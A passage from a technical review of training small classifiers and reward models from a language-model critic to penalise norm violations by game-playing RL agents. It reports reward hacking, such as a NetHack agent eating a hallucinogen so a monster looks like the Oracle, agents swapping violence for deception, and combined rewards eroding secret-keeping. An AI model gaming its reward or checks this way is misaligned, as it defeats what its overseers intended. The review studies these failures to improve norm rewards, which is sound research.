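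For a norm, the equivalent of minimally editing a response is editing a step to change only the fact that matters, such as whether the guard offered the key. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, but it seems a sensible way to get examples near the norm boundary, provided that the critic relabels the edited step and the developer checks some of the labels.

### Four kinds of small model

Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate ModernBERT classifier for each type of violation. ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers without generating any text. A final layer converts those numbers into a verdict. The team chose ModernBERT partly because it needs little computing power. An encoder is a natural first choice when the verdict depends on a short description and one action.

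Zhou and colleagues' student model is a small language model with an added output that gives a single score. It needs more computing power than an encoder, but it may be better at following a long or indirect description. Training took about three GPU-hours, so even this kind of model takes little compute to train once the labels exist.

Some small models also learn from the critic's written reasoning. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, adding the teacher's critique to the input worked better than any other existing method they tested. But the teacher then has to write a new critique for every response being scored. A student that writes its own critiques doesn't need the teacher for scoring, but it has to generate a paragraph before each score, and in this comparison it was less accurate than the student trained on plain hard preferences.

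The critic can also write a program. PAJAMA, the system from *Codifying the Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 Python functions from ten rubrics, such as relevance, readability and logical coherence. Each function scores one response at a time. PAJAMA compares a function's scores for two responses to get its vote, and the function abstains if the difference is too small. PAJAMA discards functions that do worse than chance on labelled validation examples, keeps the most accurate of the rest (between 8 and 21, depending on the dataset), and combines their votes. Over five datasets, the combined votes were 78.1% accurate, and the system judged 439 pairs a second. GPT-5 with reasoning was 85.7% accurate but judged only one pair every ten seconds.

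The abstract of *Codifying the Judge* claims that a reward model trained on the programs' verdicts beat one trained on a proprietary model's labels at "two orders of magnitude lower API cost", or about a hundredth. The paper's own figures, such as $7.21 against $363.97 for GPT-4 on one dataset, put it at about a fiftieth. The programs' advantage of roughly four points on RewardBench also starts from a low base:

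| Test | Source of training pairs | Programs' labels | GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Prometheus | 55.8% | 52.2% |
| RewardBench | JudgeLM | 61.6% | 57.5% |
| Held-out pairs | Prometheus | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Held-out pairs | JudgeLM | 82.8% | 90.2% |

Guessing would score about 50% on RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues' student reached 70.3% there with hard preferences from GPT-4o, using the same base model, the same loss and a smaller dataset. Training on GPT-4's labels gave better results on the held-out pairs, but GPT-4 had also labelled those pairs, which favours a model trained to copy it. The result supports using programs as a cheap source of labels, but is weak evidence that they are better than a good critic.

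PAJAMA also measured response quality, and rubrics about readability or evidence can't detect a theft. The advantage of programs is that a developer can read them, find the line that wrongly flags a loan as theft, and change it.

### Rare violations distort the outputs

For killing and trespassing, Mujtaba and colleagues had nearly 100 examples of violations and close to 20,000 of other actions. A classifier that always answers "no" would be right about 99.5% of the time on such data, a more extreme case of the problem with Kwon and colleagues' baseline. To keep the negative examples from dominating training, Mujtaba and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each, chosen at random, but this discarded nearly all of the negative examples.

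It also changes what the outputs mean, because the classifier learns probabilities for a world in which half of all actions are violations. To convert an output p to a real-world probability, the developer multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by the true ratio of violations to other actions, here 1 to 200, and converts the result back to a probability. An output of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 0.045, or a probability of about 4%. A violation is more likely than not only when the output exceeds about 0.995. Giving violations 200 times the weight in the loss preserves the data but distorts the outputs in the same way.

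With a cut-off of 0.5 and no correction, a classifier like this flags many harmless actions, as Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers did. The researchers suggest adjusting the cut-off in future work. Their agent used the classifiers only to compare the actions available in a scene, with a formula that cancels any shift common to all the actions. Such a shift does not cancel when the classifier's output is subtracted from the reward as a penalty.

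The odds correction works only if the developer knows the true ratio and sampled at random within each class. Selecting steps by searching for words like "attack" breaks the second condition. The developer can instead calibrate on the random sample set aside at the start, fitting two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a·z + b) matches the labels, where z is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. The sample must be large, because at one violation in 200 steps, 1,000 random steps contain only about five violations. If the critic is overconfident, calibrating against its labels won't correct that.

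A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on hard cases. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's probability that a mathematical answer was correct as the reward. The judge was slightly underconfident on the full training set, but on hard problems its average probability was 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. It was still good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, and the paper proposes recalibrating it on about a hundred labelled hard answers. A developer could recalibrate a norm model in the same way, using labelled cases near the norm's boundary, though the correction may not suit other cases.

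### Turning the output into a penalty

A thresholded penalty subtracts the full λ whenever p exceeds a threshold τ, while a graded penalty subtracts λ·p. One of Mujtaba and colleagues' baseline agents has an "artificial conscience" that is thresholded, but it lowers the agent's estimate of an action's value instead of the reward.

In the guardroom, stealing the key leads to 10 points and doing the guard a favour leads to 6. If λ is 5 and the small model outputs 0.6 for the theft, a threshold of 0.5 triggers the full penalty, which reduces the theft's value to 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent does the favour. A graded penalty subtracts only 5 × 0.6 = 3, which leaves 7, so the agent steals the key. The graded penalty would deter the theft only if λ were above 4/0.6, or about 6.7.

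The thresholded penalty is sensitive to small changes in the model's output near the threshold. If a slightly different command lowers the output from 0.51 to 0.49, the agent avoids the whole penalty, while a graded penalty changes by only 0.1. But a graded penalty also penalizes harmless steps. If the model outputs 0.02 for each one, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, or 10 points over 100 steps, as much as the theft would earn. The agent may then learn to end the game early. One compromise is to apply no penalty below a low threshold and a graded penalty above it.

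If missing a violation is c times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag a step when p, the probability of a violation, is above 1/(1 + c). For c = 4, that threshold is 0.2. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, and training on hard labels can distort them. Hard labels keep only the critic's more likely answer, which applies a threshold of 0.5 before training begins. A step the critic scored at 0.3 is therefore labeled as permitted, and a small model that learns this label well will score it close to 0, so lowering the threshold to 0.2 afterwards won't catch it.

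## Should the small model be trained beforehand or while the agent learns?

A developer can finish the small model before the agent starts training, or keep labelling steps and refitting the model while the agent learns. Finishing it beforehand lets the developer test the reward before using it, but the labels come from an earlier agent's play and may not cover what the new agent does. Labelling and refitting during training keeps the labels current, but the agent must learn from a changing reward.

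The clearest comparison of the two approaches comes from experiments in the dungeon game NetHack, where the labels concerned game progress rather than norms. The findings on data, speed and the number of labels should carry over fairly well to a norm critic, but some of the steps that turned labels into rewards suit a bonus for progress and would weaken a penalty for violations.

### Motif: label first, then train

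NetHack shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built a reward from these messages in three stages:

1. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model, read 500,000 pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested more progress, or neither.
2. A small network that read only the message learned to score messages so that the scores reproduced those choices, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
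3. A new agent trained on the scores, either alone or together with the game's own reward. The small network stayed fixed throughout.

An agent trained only on the distilled reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning with reusable skills, uses Motif's three stages as its example of learning a reward from a language model's feedback.

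The first stage needs varied messages. To get them, Klissarov and colleagues trained ten earlier agents for a billion steps each to maximise the game score, and saved 100 episodes from each agent every 100 million steps. The pairs therefore covered both beginner and practised play. When they removed the best episodes, or both the best and the worst, performance barely fell until about 100,000 pairs were left, then collapsed at a few tens of thousands. Each cut reduced both the variety and the number of pairs, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

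Zheng and colleagues object that the data for training the small model beforehand is expensive, and that collecting it often requires a workable reward, which the small model was supposed to provide. The objection is weaker for norms, because a developer who wants to add a norm penalty usually has a task reward already. An agent trained on that reward alone will steal whenever stealing increases its reward, so its play should contain plenty of violations for the critic to label.

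### The Oracle that wasn't there

One NetHack task rewards the agent for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Agents trained on Motif's reward plus the task reward succeeded in about 30% of attempts, even though they almost never left the first level.

The agent had found a loophole. It waited for a yellow mould, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters change appearance. The agent stayed near one without attacking until it looked like the Oracle. The environment checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

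The agent exploited the environment's check here, and the small model was working as intended. But agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone can produce unwanted behaviour when combined. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, reports the researchers' guess that the distilled reward made the agent explore further and therefore reach rarer parts of the game. Developers nearly always add a norm penalty to a task reward, so they have to test the two together.

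The wording of the critic's prompt also mattered. With a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. When the researchers closed the loophole, agents trained with the original prompt could do this too, though they succeeded less often than before. A small model could agree closely with the critic under either wording, so measuring agreement wouldn't have revealed the problem. If the budget allows, a developer should label with two wordings and compare the resulting agents.

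### Parts of a progress reward that don't suit a norm

Motif doesn't use the small network's score s directly. It sets the reward to 0 if s is below the median, and otherwise to

r = s / N³

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. Both adjustments helped in NetHack, and both would be mistakes in a norm penalty.

The cut-off at the median removes noise from low scores, but those are the scores that matter for a norm. The messages that the small network scored lowest included one about kicking a pet kitten and a prompt to confirm an attack on Sneem, whom the game doesn't treat as an enemy. After the cut-off, both earned 0, the same as any dull message in the lower half.

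Dividing by N³ stops the agent from collecting the same bonus over and over. Without it, Motif's agents got stuck in loops, seeking out objects that their set of actions didn't let them use. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) adapted Motif to images in *SENSEI* and saw a similar problem when the distilled reward was the agent's only reward. The agent fetched a key, carried it to a locked chest, and hovered there, because standing beside the chest kept producing reward and opening it ended the episode. If a penalty were divided the same way, it would shrink with each repeat offence. The second theft in an episode would bring an eighth of the first theft's penalty, and the tenth a thousandth.

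The closest thing to a norm in the Motif experiments is the treatment of the player's pet. Agents trained on the game score killed it 99.4% of the time, since killing it earns points. Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed it 33.4% of the time, with large differences between runs. Much of this improvement could come from no longer rewarding the agent for killing the pet, because the median cut-off had probably removed any penalty for hurting it. Klissarov and colleagues credit the reward with capturing a human intuition, which may also be part of the explanation.

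The critic's default judgment was also easy to override. When the prompt asked the critic to prefer agents that fight, a message about attacking the little dog was among those that rose most in the small network's ranking. This is another reason to state the norm in the prompt, even though a critic prompted about progress may rate cruelty poorly by default.

### ONI: label while the agent plays

Zheng and colleagues designed their system, ONI, to work without a dataset collected in advance. One machine runs 480 copies of NetHack and trains the policy. It puts new messages in a queue, and a second machine labels as many as it can using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Labeling is asynchronous, so the game never pauses for a label. When a label comes back, ONI stores it and uses it for the reward from then on.

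The queue is last-in, first-out, so the critic labels the newest message first. This keeps the labels close to what the policy is doing now, but an older message may wait a long time for a label or never get one. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for its simplicity and suggest picking messages by the small model's uncertainty instead.

ONI can turn the labels into a reward in three ways:

- **Stored verdicts.** The critic marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and ONI keeps the verdicts in a hash table, a structure for fast lookup. Any message that isn't in the table earns 0.
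- **A classifier.** A small network learns from the same verdicts and also judges messages the critic hasn't seen. The agent gets the reward when the network's output is above 0.5.
- **A ranking model.** The critic compares pairs of messages, as in Motif, and a small network learns graded scores.

The system ran about 32,000 game steps a second without any labelling, 30,000 with stored verdicts, and 26,000 with the classifier. The classifier run was therefore 19% slower than the run without labelling, mostly because of training and running the small network, since the critic ran on its own machine. Over a full run of 2 billion steps, the critic labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly 12 a second.

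The classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it did well but fell behind. When the agents had no task reward, the classifier beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. So collecting a dataset in advance wasn't necessary in this game.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues is closer to a test of norms, because its prompts contained prohibitions. In one prompt, they told the critic to favour collecting gold but never fighting, and in another to favour fighting but never collecting gold. With stored verdicts as the reward, each agent concentrated on its own goal. With a simpler reward, which measured how similar the words of a message were to the words of the goal, the two agents behaved almost identically. Both goals mention gold and monsters, and comparing words alone doesn't show which of them is forbidden.

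In the Motif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues got better agents by using larger versions of Llama 2 as the critic, but Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on two tasks. A small, recent language model can evidently tell whether killing a goblin is progress, but that doesn't mean it can tell a loan from a theft.

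### When stored verdicts are enough

The table of stored verdicts did surprisingly well, often nearly matching the classifier. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how often the same useful messages recur in the early part of NetHack. For a message already in the table, there is no copying error, because the table returns the critic's own verdict. A learned model is more useful the more new steps differ from old ones.

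Giving the critic four GPUs instead of one roughly doubled the number of labels but made no significant difference to the agents, probably because many of the extra labels were redundant. A developer in this position would do better to choose more carefully which messages to label than to collect more labels.

When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the 810,000 labels, or about 8,100 for 2 billion steps, the agents with stored verdicts did much worse, while those with the classifier did about as well as before. The table of stored verdicts lost nearly all its entries and gave 0 for everything else, but the classifier could still learn from "You kill the newt!" that killing a jackal would be progress too.

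The ranking model was no better than the classifier, even though it can score a rare artefact above a few gold pieces. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their tasks cover too little of the game for such differences to matter. For norms, severity matters when an agent has to choose between two violations, so this result is a weak reason to use only yes-or-no labels.

In one version of the ranking model, ONI kept only one copy of each distinct message before sampling pairs for the critic, and the agents failed to learn. There were about 70,000 distinct messages, so the blank message, which appears very often in play, was no more likely to be picked than a message that had appeared once. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the small model never learning a reliable score for the messages the agent met most. Adding extra violations to a norm dataset carries the same risk if they crowd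 out ordinary steps, because a slightly wrong score for a common action like "open door" could do more harm than a very wrong score for one the agent rarely tries.

Caching works less well for most norms than for NetHack's messages, because each entry has to include the context as well as the command, and the more context an entry includes, the less often it recurs.

In ONI, an unknown message earns no bonus, but in a table of norm verdicts, an unknown violation would carry no penalty. Suppose an agent commits 1,000 violations, 700 of them in forms the critic has already judged correctly. The table catches those 700 and misses the other 300. A classifier that detects 80% of violations, old and new alike, catches 800. Checking the table first and using the classifier for the rest would catch the 700 plus 80% of the remaining 300, for a total of 940. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this combination,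 but it takes little more computation than the classifier alone.

Changing the threshold of ONI's classifier had little effect, and using its raw output as the reward worked about as well. This probably won't transfer to the norm boundary. Zheng and colleagues never asked the critic about the same message twice, so each message had a single hard label, and they think this is why the classifier's outputs drifted towards 0 or 1 during training. When almost no outputs are near the middle, the threshold's position matters little.

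### A stale reward or a moving one

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data the model was trained on. Suppose the developer collects labels from an agent that steals the guard's key whenever it can. The small model learns to recognise theft, and the next agent, penalised for stealing, stops taking the key. It might instead lie to the guard or get a companion to take the key. The first agent had no reason to do either, so the dataset contains few examples of these actions and the small model's scores for them are unreliable. If it penalises them too little, the policy will learn to do them more often.

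*SENSEI* gives some evidence of how much the first dataset matters, though its labels measured how interesting an image was. The agent that collected the starting data had no task reward and sought out what it couldn't yet predict, which avoids Motif's need for agents trained on the game score. GPT-4 then compared pairs of images, and Sancaktar and colleagues fixed the reward before the main training began. Comparing two sources of starting data, they found that the new agent partly reinforced trends already in the data. They suggest a second round of labeling, using data from the new agent's own play.

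An online model avoids much of this staleness, but the agent estimates each action's value from past rewards, and those estimates go out of date when the reward model changes. In the guardroom example, the theft earns 10 points, the favour earns 6, and the penalty is 5 times the small model's output. If an early version of the model gives the theft 0.2, the theft is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, and the agent learns to steal. If a later version gives it 0.9, the theft is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 points, and the favour is better. By then the agent may try the favour so rarely that it takes a long time to discover this.

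The danger is greatest at the start, when the model has few labels. To avoid overfitting, ONI updates its small network only a little with each new batch until it has 25,000 labels, and then trains it continuously. The agent is already learning from the reward during that period.

Ranking models have an additional problem because their scores have no natural zero. Motif calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores once, from its fixed dataset, and uses them to standardise the scores. ONI's data keeps changing, so its ranking model uses a running mean and standard deviation instead. Suppose a theft has a raw violation score of 3 when the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so its standardised score is (3 − 1)/1 = 2. If the agent then becomes better behaved, the mean might fall to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.4. The same theft would score (3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 7, which more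 than triples the penalty even though the raw score is unchanged. A yes-or-no classifier with a fixed penalty doesn't have this problem.

A reward that changes during training can be useful when the aim is progress. *RetroAgent* (2026) changes its reward deliberately, giving a bonus only when an attempt gets further than the best earlier result on the same task. A norm penalty shouldn't depend on the agent's past behavior, since theft is equally forbidden however much the agent stole before.

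Labelling during training is still used. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model compares segments of traffic data while the controller learns, and the system adds each preference to a dataset. It drops pairs the language model isn't confident about, much as Mujtaba and colleagues dropped disputed records. Motif and ONI keep such pairs and train the small model to treat the two items as equal, which is safer near the norm boundary.

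The strongest reason to train a norm model beforehand is that the developer can test it first. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) reran Motif's procedure in simple grid games, using 5,000 pairs per game and hiding the agent's goal from the labelling model. The reward model correctly predicted the labels on held-out pairs 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. In 78.8% of its replies, the labelling model mentioned a task or mission that nobody had given it. One pair showed the same scene twice, with the agent doing nothing in one case and picking up an object in the other. The labelling model preferred doing nothing because it assumed the task was to walk somewhere.

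Dai and colleagues tested Motif as a rival to their own method, under conditions where it could hardly succeed, so its failure is weak evidence about Motif in general. But the held-out test can reveal this kind of failure before any agent trains on the reward. In ONI's design, the agent starts learning before there are enough labels for a convincing test. The test measures only agreement, though, so a critic that invented the same wrong norm every time would pass.

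For a norm, the best starting point is a model trained and tested beforehand on play from an agent that had no penalty. The developer can hold this model fixed while the policy adapts, then label a sample of the new behaviour and replace the model with a tested new version. The reward changes only when the developer chooses, and the agent has time to relearn between changes. Neither Klissarov and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tried this schedule, so a developer would have to find out by experiment how long each round should last.

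## What have small norm models done to the behaviour of agents?

Small norm models have reduced violations in text games, though the agents sometimes scored far fewer points as a result. In most of these experiments, the small model influenced the agent's choice of action rather than supplying its reward, and most of the labels came from people. The results are therefore good evidence that a small classifier can recognise violations well enough to change behaviour, but weaker evidence about rewards distilled from a language-model critic.

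### Two ways to use a classifier

Mujtaba and colleagues at the software company Kitware steered agents through ten of MACHIAVELLI's text games, in which each scene offers a list of actions. For each game, they trained an agent for 50,000 steps only to collect points. The agent learns a value Q(s, a), which estimates how many points will follow if it takes action a in scene s.

Separately, they trained 15 ModernBERT classifiers on the crowdworkers' labels. Ten detect violations such as killing, stealing and deception, four detect kinds of power, and one detects harm to other characters' well-being. On games outside their training data, the classifiers labelled an average of 88.8% of actions correctly. Their average recall, the share of real cases they caught, was 89.6%, though they also raised many false alarms.

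The classifiers come in only after the agent has finished training. To steer the agent away from one violation, the method takes that classifier's score for every available action, reverses the signs, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The action least likely to be a violation gets the highest probability. Call these probabilities P_attribute, and those based on the agent's own values P_RL. The agent then chooses according to

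π(a) = (1 − α)·P_RL(a) + α·P_attribute(a)

where α runs from 0 (the agent's values alone) to 1 (the classifier alone).

Suppose the agent would steal the guard's key with probability 0.8 and do him a favour with probability 0.2, and a confident classifier gives the two actions 0.02 and 0.98. At α = 0.5, the probability of theft is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41. A perfect classifier could lower it only to 0.4, because the agent's original probabilities still have half the weight.

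The benchmark's creators had used a different rule, which works during training:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ·1[f(s, a) > γ]

This is the thresholded "artificial conscience", whose harm score f comes from a fine-tuned encoder. The bracket equals 1 if f is above γ and 0 otherwise, so the formula subtracts λ only from the values of flagged actions.

### The price in points

Mujtaba and colleagues counted violations against the benchmark's reference labels, which combine the judgments of several experts. The table scales violations so that the random agent has 100, and shows points as a percentage of those available in the game. The oracle agent uses the reference labels themselves to avoid violations.

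| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 34 | 30 |

The penalty seems to offer the better trade-off between violations and points. It removed most of the extra violations and kept 93% of the points, while steering at α = 0.5 kept only 53%. Steering at α = 0.2 left as many violations as the penalty but kept far fewer points.

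But comparing totals puts steering at a disadvantage, because each steered agent avoided only one kind of violation, while the penalty covered all kinds at once. The table averages the steered agents' points and total violations. Steering could reduce the violation it targeted more than the penalty did, as the deception column shows. This advantage weakens when an agent is steered against several violations at once, because the method averages the classifiers' probabilities and each classifier has less influence. At α = 0.5, deception fell to 79 when it was the only target and to between 88 and 90 when the agent had a second target.

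The formula may explain why steering loses so many points. In a scene where no action is wrong, the classifier gives every action a similar score, so P_attribute is close to a random choice. With α = 1, the agent earned 11.9% of the points, almost exactly what the random agent earned. With α = 0.5, about half of its choices in harmless scenes are close to random too. The penalty changes nothing in those scenes. A developer could probably keep more points by steering only when the classifier flags something, although Mujtaba and colleagues didn't test this. Some of the loss is unavoidable because some achievements in these games require a violation.

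The scores behind these averages varied widely between games. For killing, the unsteered agent averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games. The improvements in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. For physical harm, the paper gives two conflicting pairs of scores for the steered agents (85 and 62 in one place, 104 and 91 in another), so neither pair is safe to rely on.

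The main attraction of steering is that a developer can change α or the target violation at any time without retraining. But adding it to the penalty-trained agent gained little. At α = 0.2, steering lowered that agent's violations from 106 to 104 and its points from 27.7 to 18.3.

The same control can also encourage violations. Mujtaba and colleagues flipped the sign and applied the classifiers to the penalty-trained agent. With α at 0.8, the agent's deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than that of the agent trained only for points. Anyone who can change these settings can therefore undo the effect of the penalty.

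### Filtering the options in advance

Both rules need a short list of actions to choose from. In the Infocom adventures that Hendrycks and colleagues annotated, players type their own commands, and a game of average difficulty allows around 10¹⁴ of them at each step. The agent therefore needs a way to propose a few sensible ones. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues built the norm into this proposal stage in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022). Their agent, GALAD, gets its options from a language model of only 117 million parameters, which learned to suggest commands from transcripts of other text games.

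The norm labels came from a language model called Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Calling it at every step of the game was computationally infeasible, so Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran it over the transcripts instead. Delphi estimated the probability that each command was bad in its context, P_bad, and the small model's usual training loss L for that command became

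λ·(1 − P_bad)·L

where λ is a constant. If Delphi gives "take key from guard" a P_bad of 0.9, that example has a tenth of the influence of a harmless one, and the small model rarely learns to suggest it. The agent then trains on the game's own reward, with no norm model running.

The paper's abstract reports 25% less harmful behaviour than the best earlier agent, which had a conscience model like the one used for the penalty in MACHIAVELLI. That figure measures harm relative to progress in the game, and harm itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. However, the earlier agent had learned its commands from fewer transcripts. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues gave it the same transcripts as GALAD, its harm score rose to 2.16, so GALAD caused 42% less harm on equal data. GALAD also completed slightly more of the games (3.76%, compared with 3.62%), so filtering the options didn't reduce progress as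 steering did in MACHIAVELLI. These low completion rates show that all of the agents were poor players, and better ones might face temptations that these never reached.

GALAD is the closest of the game experiments to distilling a language-model critic. But its small model learned which commands to propose, and a developer can't use that as a reward.

### How much would a perfect classifier help?

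The oracle in MACHIAVELLI gives an idea of how many violations better classifiers might prevent. It cut deception by 66 points compared with random play, while the agent steered entirely by its deception classifier cut it by 35. For unfair treatment of other characters, the oracle scored 23 and the steered agent 90. The fairness classifier was also by far the least accurate, at 67%, which is consistent with classifier errors accounting for much of the gap.

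Stealing fits less well. The classifier caught 98% of thefts, yet the steered agent scored 71 and the oracle 43, so missed thefts can't explain most of the difference. False alarms may explain some of it. The steering rule may too, because an agent that chooses by probability sometimes takes an action its classifier ranks as worse. The two agents also make different choices early on and reach different scenes, so their totals don't compare the same decisions. Because people wrote the labels, the gap includes no error from copying a language model and can't show how closely a small model would match a language-model critic.

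Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of this comparison. They added a rule like the MACHIAVELLI penalty to GALAD, once with scores from a smaller relative of Delphi and once with the game's own annotations. Using the annotations instead of the small model's scores cut harm by about two thirds, from 1.33 to 0.45, and left completion nearly unchanged.

The annotations are an imperfect test of whether the small model is right, because they ignore context. For example, they always count breaking into a house as bad. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed people 210 of the annotated situations with the preceding 15 turns and asked them to judge each as good or bad. These judgments agreed with the annotations only 67% of the time. Some of the small model's apparent errors may therefore be cases where the annotations are wrong or where people would disagree.

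### One violation in place of another

Total violations can also fall while particular kinds increase. The philosophers Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that a machine can embody moral values, citing MACHIAVELLI's original results as evidence. In those results, the agent with the artificial conscience behaved better than the plain agent in ten categories but worse in three (deception, betrayal and trespassing).

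Swoboda and Lauwaert explain the deception result by pointing to the training labels. The conscience learned what is immoral from the everyday-morality part of a dataset called ETHICS, whose labels reflect people's intuitions. MACHIAVELLI counts white lies and lies of omission as deception, but ETHICS doesn't clearly label them as immoral. On their account, the conscience followed its training data and so missed lies that the benchmark counts. For betrayal, they suggest that the agent may have faced scenes in which it was the more ethical option. They mention trespassing only briefly, noting that a worthy achievement such as solving a mystery may require it. They say that they could not verify these explanations without access to the data.

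The input format could also cause errors. The conscience model received each action as a short sentence beginning with "I", without the surrounding scene, so it couldn't distinguish a borrowed key from a stolen one.

The result may not be robust, either. When Mujtaba and colleagues applied the same conscience in their ten games, deception fell from 142 to 98 and trespassing from 197 to 102. (They didn't measure betrayal.) The choice of games or chance variation between runs could explain the difference from the earlier result.

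They also found that steered agents that killed and physically harmed others less tended to deceive and spy more, and vice versa. They attribute this to how the games are written, where a lie is often the milder alternative to a fight. An agent steered away from violence may therefore lie more often. A developer should look at each type of violation separately and decide beforehand which substitutions are acceptable.

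### Putting the small model in the reward

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also tried the setup closest to a distilled norm reward. They reduced GALAD's reward at every step in proportion to how unacceptable the smaller relative of Delphi rated the action. Harm rose from 1.26 to 1.53, and completion fell from 3.76% to 2.45%. The same small model worsened the results much less when it adjusted the agent's choices instead of its reward.

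The paper attributes the poor result to noise and to the difficulty of pursuing two objectives at once. The form of the penalty may also have contributed, since a proportional penalty slightly reduces the reward for harmless steps too. This was one implementation, using a 2022 model trained on human judgments rather than distilled from the larger one. It still suggests that a norm model accurate enough to guide choices can do harm when used as a reward.

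Language-model labels gave better results in conversation, although the reward there wasn't about norms. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained agents for role-played conversations such as negotiations. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and scored every utterance from 0 to 1 for its contribution to the result. The utterance's label was this score multiplied by the score for the whole conversation. For example, if a conversation scored 8 for reaching the agent's goal, an utterance that earned 0.5 was labelled 4. GPT-4o also scored how well each utterance maintained the relationship and gathered knowledge. Yu and colleagues then rescaled the three scores and averaged them.

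A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to predict the combined label from the conversation up to that utterance, and its predictions were the reward for an agent of the same size. On 14 difficult scenarios, the agent's average goal score rose from 6.76 to 7.81. When GPT-4o labelled each utterance without seeing what followed, the score was only 6.69. Labels that took later utterances into account evidently improved the small model, even though it never saw those utterances itself. Such labels might also help with some norms. A false promise, for example, may look harmless until the speaker breaks it, whereas a theft is usually recognisable when it happens.

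GPT-4o also evaluated the trained agents, which probably inflated the method's scores. Compared with an earlier training method, the average goal score rose by 0.97 when GPT-4o rated the agents and by 0.48 when people did. Exploitation could explain part of that difference, although four other language models also rated the agents as improved.

### What the reward leaves out

Yu and colleagues also tested whether agents kept secrets and followed social rules, neither of which earned any reward. Over the full set of 90 scenarios, the average score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61. Agents trained on only one of the three rewards scored between −0.03 and −0.06, so the decline appeared only when the rewards were combined, much like the Oracle trick that Klissarov and colleagues found in NetHack. The score for following social rules barely changed, from −0.06 to −0.08. With other weightings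 of the same three rewards, however, the score for secrets fell as low as −1.31 and the score for social rules as low as −0.33. A developer who changes the weights should therefore repeat the norm tests, even if the reward model stays the same.

In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Tamber, Puri and colleagues trained agents to follow a real norm, sharing private information appropriately. The agents search sources such as emails, calendars and saved memories, then write a message for the user. A good message leaves out what the recipient shouldn't know but includes what the task requires. The labels came from 599 people, who compared pairs of messages, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choices.

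Tamber and colleagues used these annotations in two kinds of reward and trained an agent with each, following the same procedure. In the first, a language model judged new messages using people's annotations of two earlier messages for the same task. In the second, a reward model trained on the annotations judged new messages without referring to them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro evaluated the agents on 200 new tasks, guided by human annotations.

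| Agent | Reward | Leaks | Omits | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained reward model | 35.1% | 60.1% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Judge with annotations | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (before training) | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge with annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
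| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | None (before training) | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training with the reward model greatly reduced leaks, but partly because the agents learned to say less, and omissions rose by 9 to 18 percentage points. With the judge with annotations, all three agents wrote more messages that had neither fault, even though two of them leaked slightly more than with the reward model. All three remained far behind GPT-5.5, which avoided both faults 63% of the time without this training.

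The difference between the two rewards doesn't measure what is lost in distillation. The judge had the omission labels and written explanations, but the reward model never received the explanations or learned from the labels. Tamber and colleagues left the labels out of its training because people had marked too few omissions. The reward model was also the same size as the judge, since both started from the same model as the agent. The evaluators read human annotations, which may have favoured the judge because it worked in the same way.

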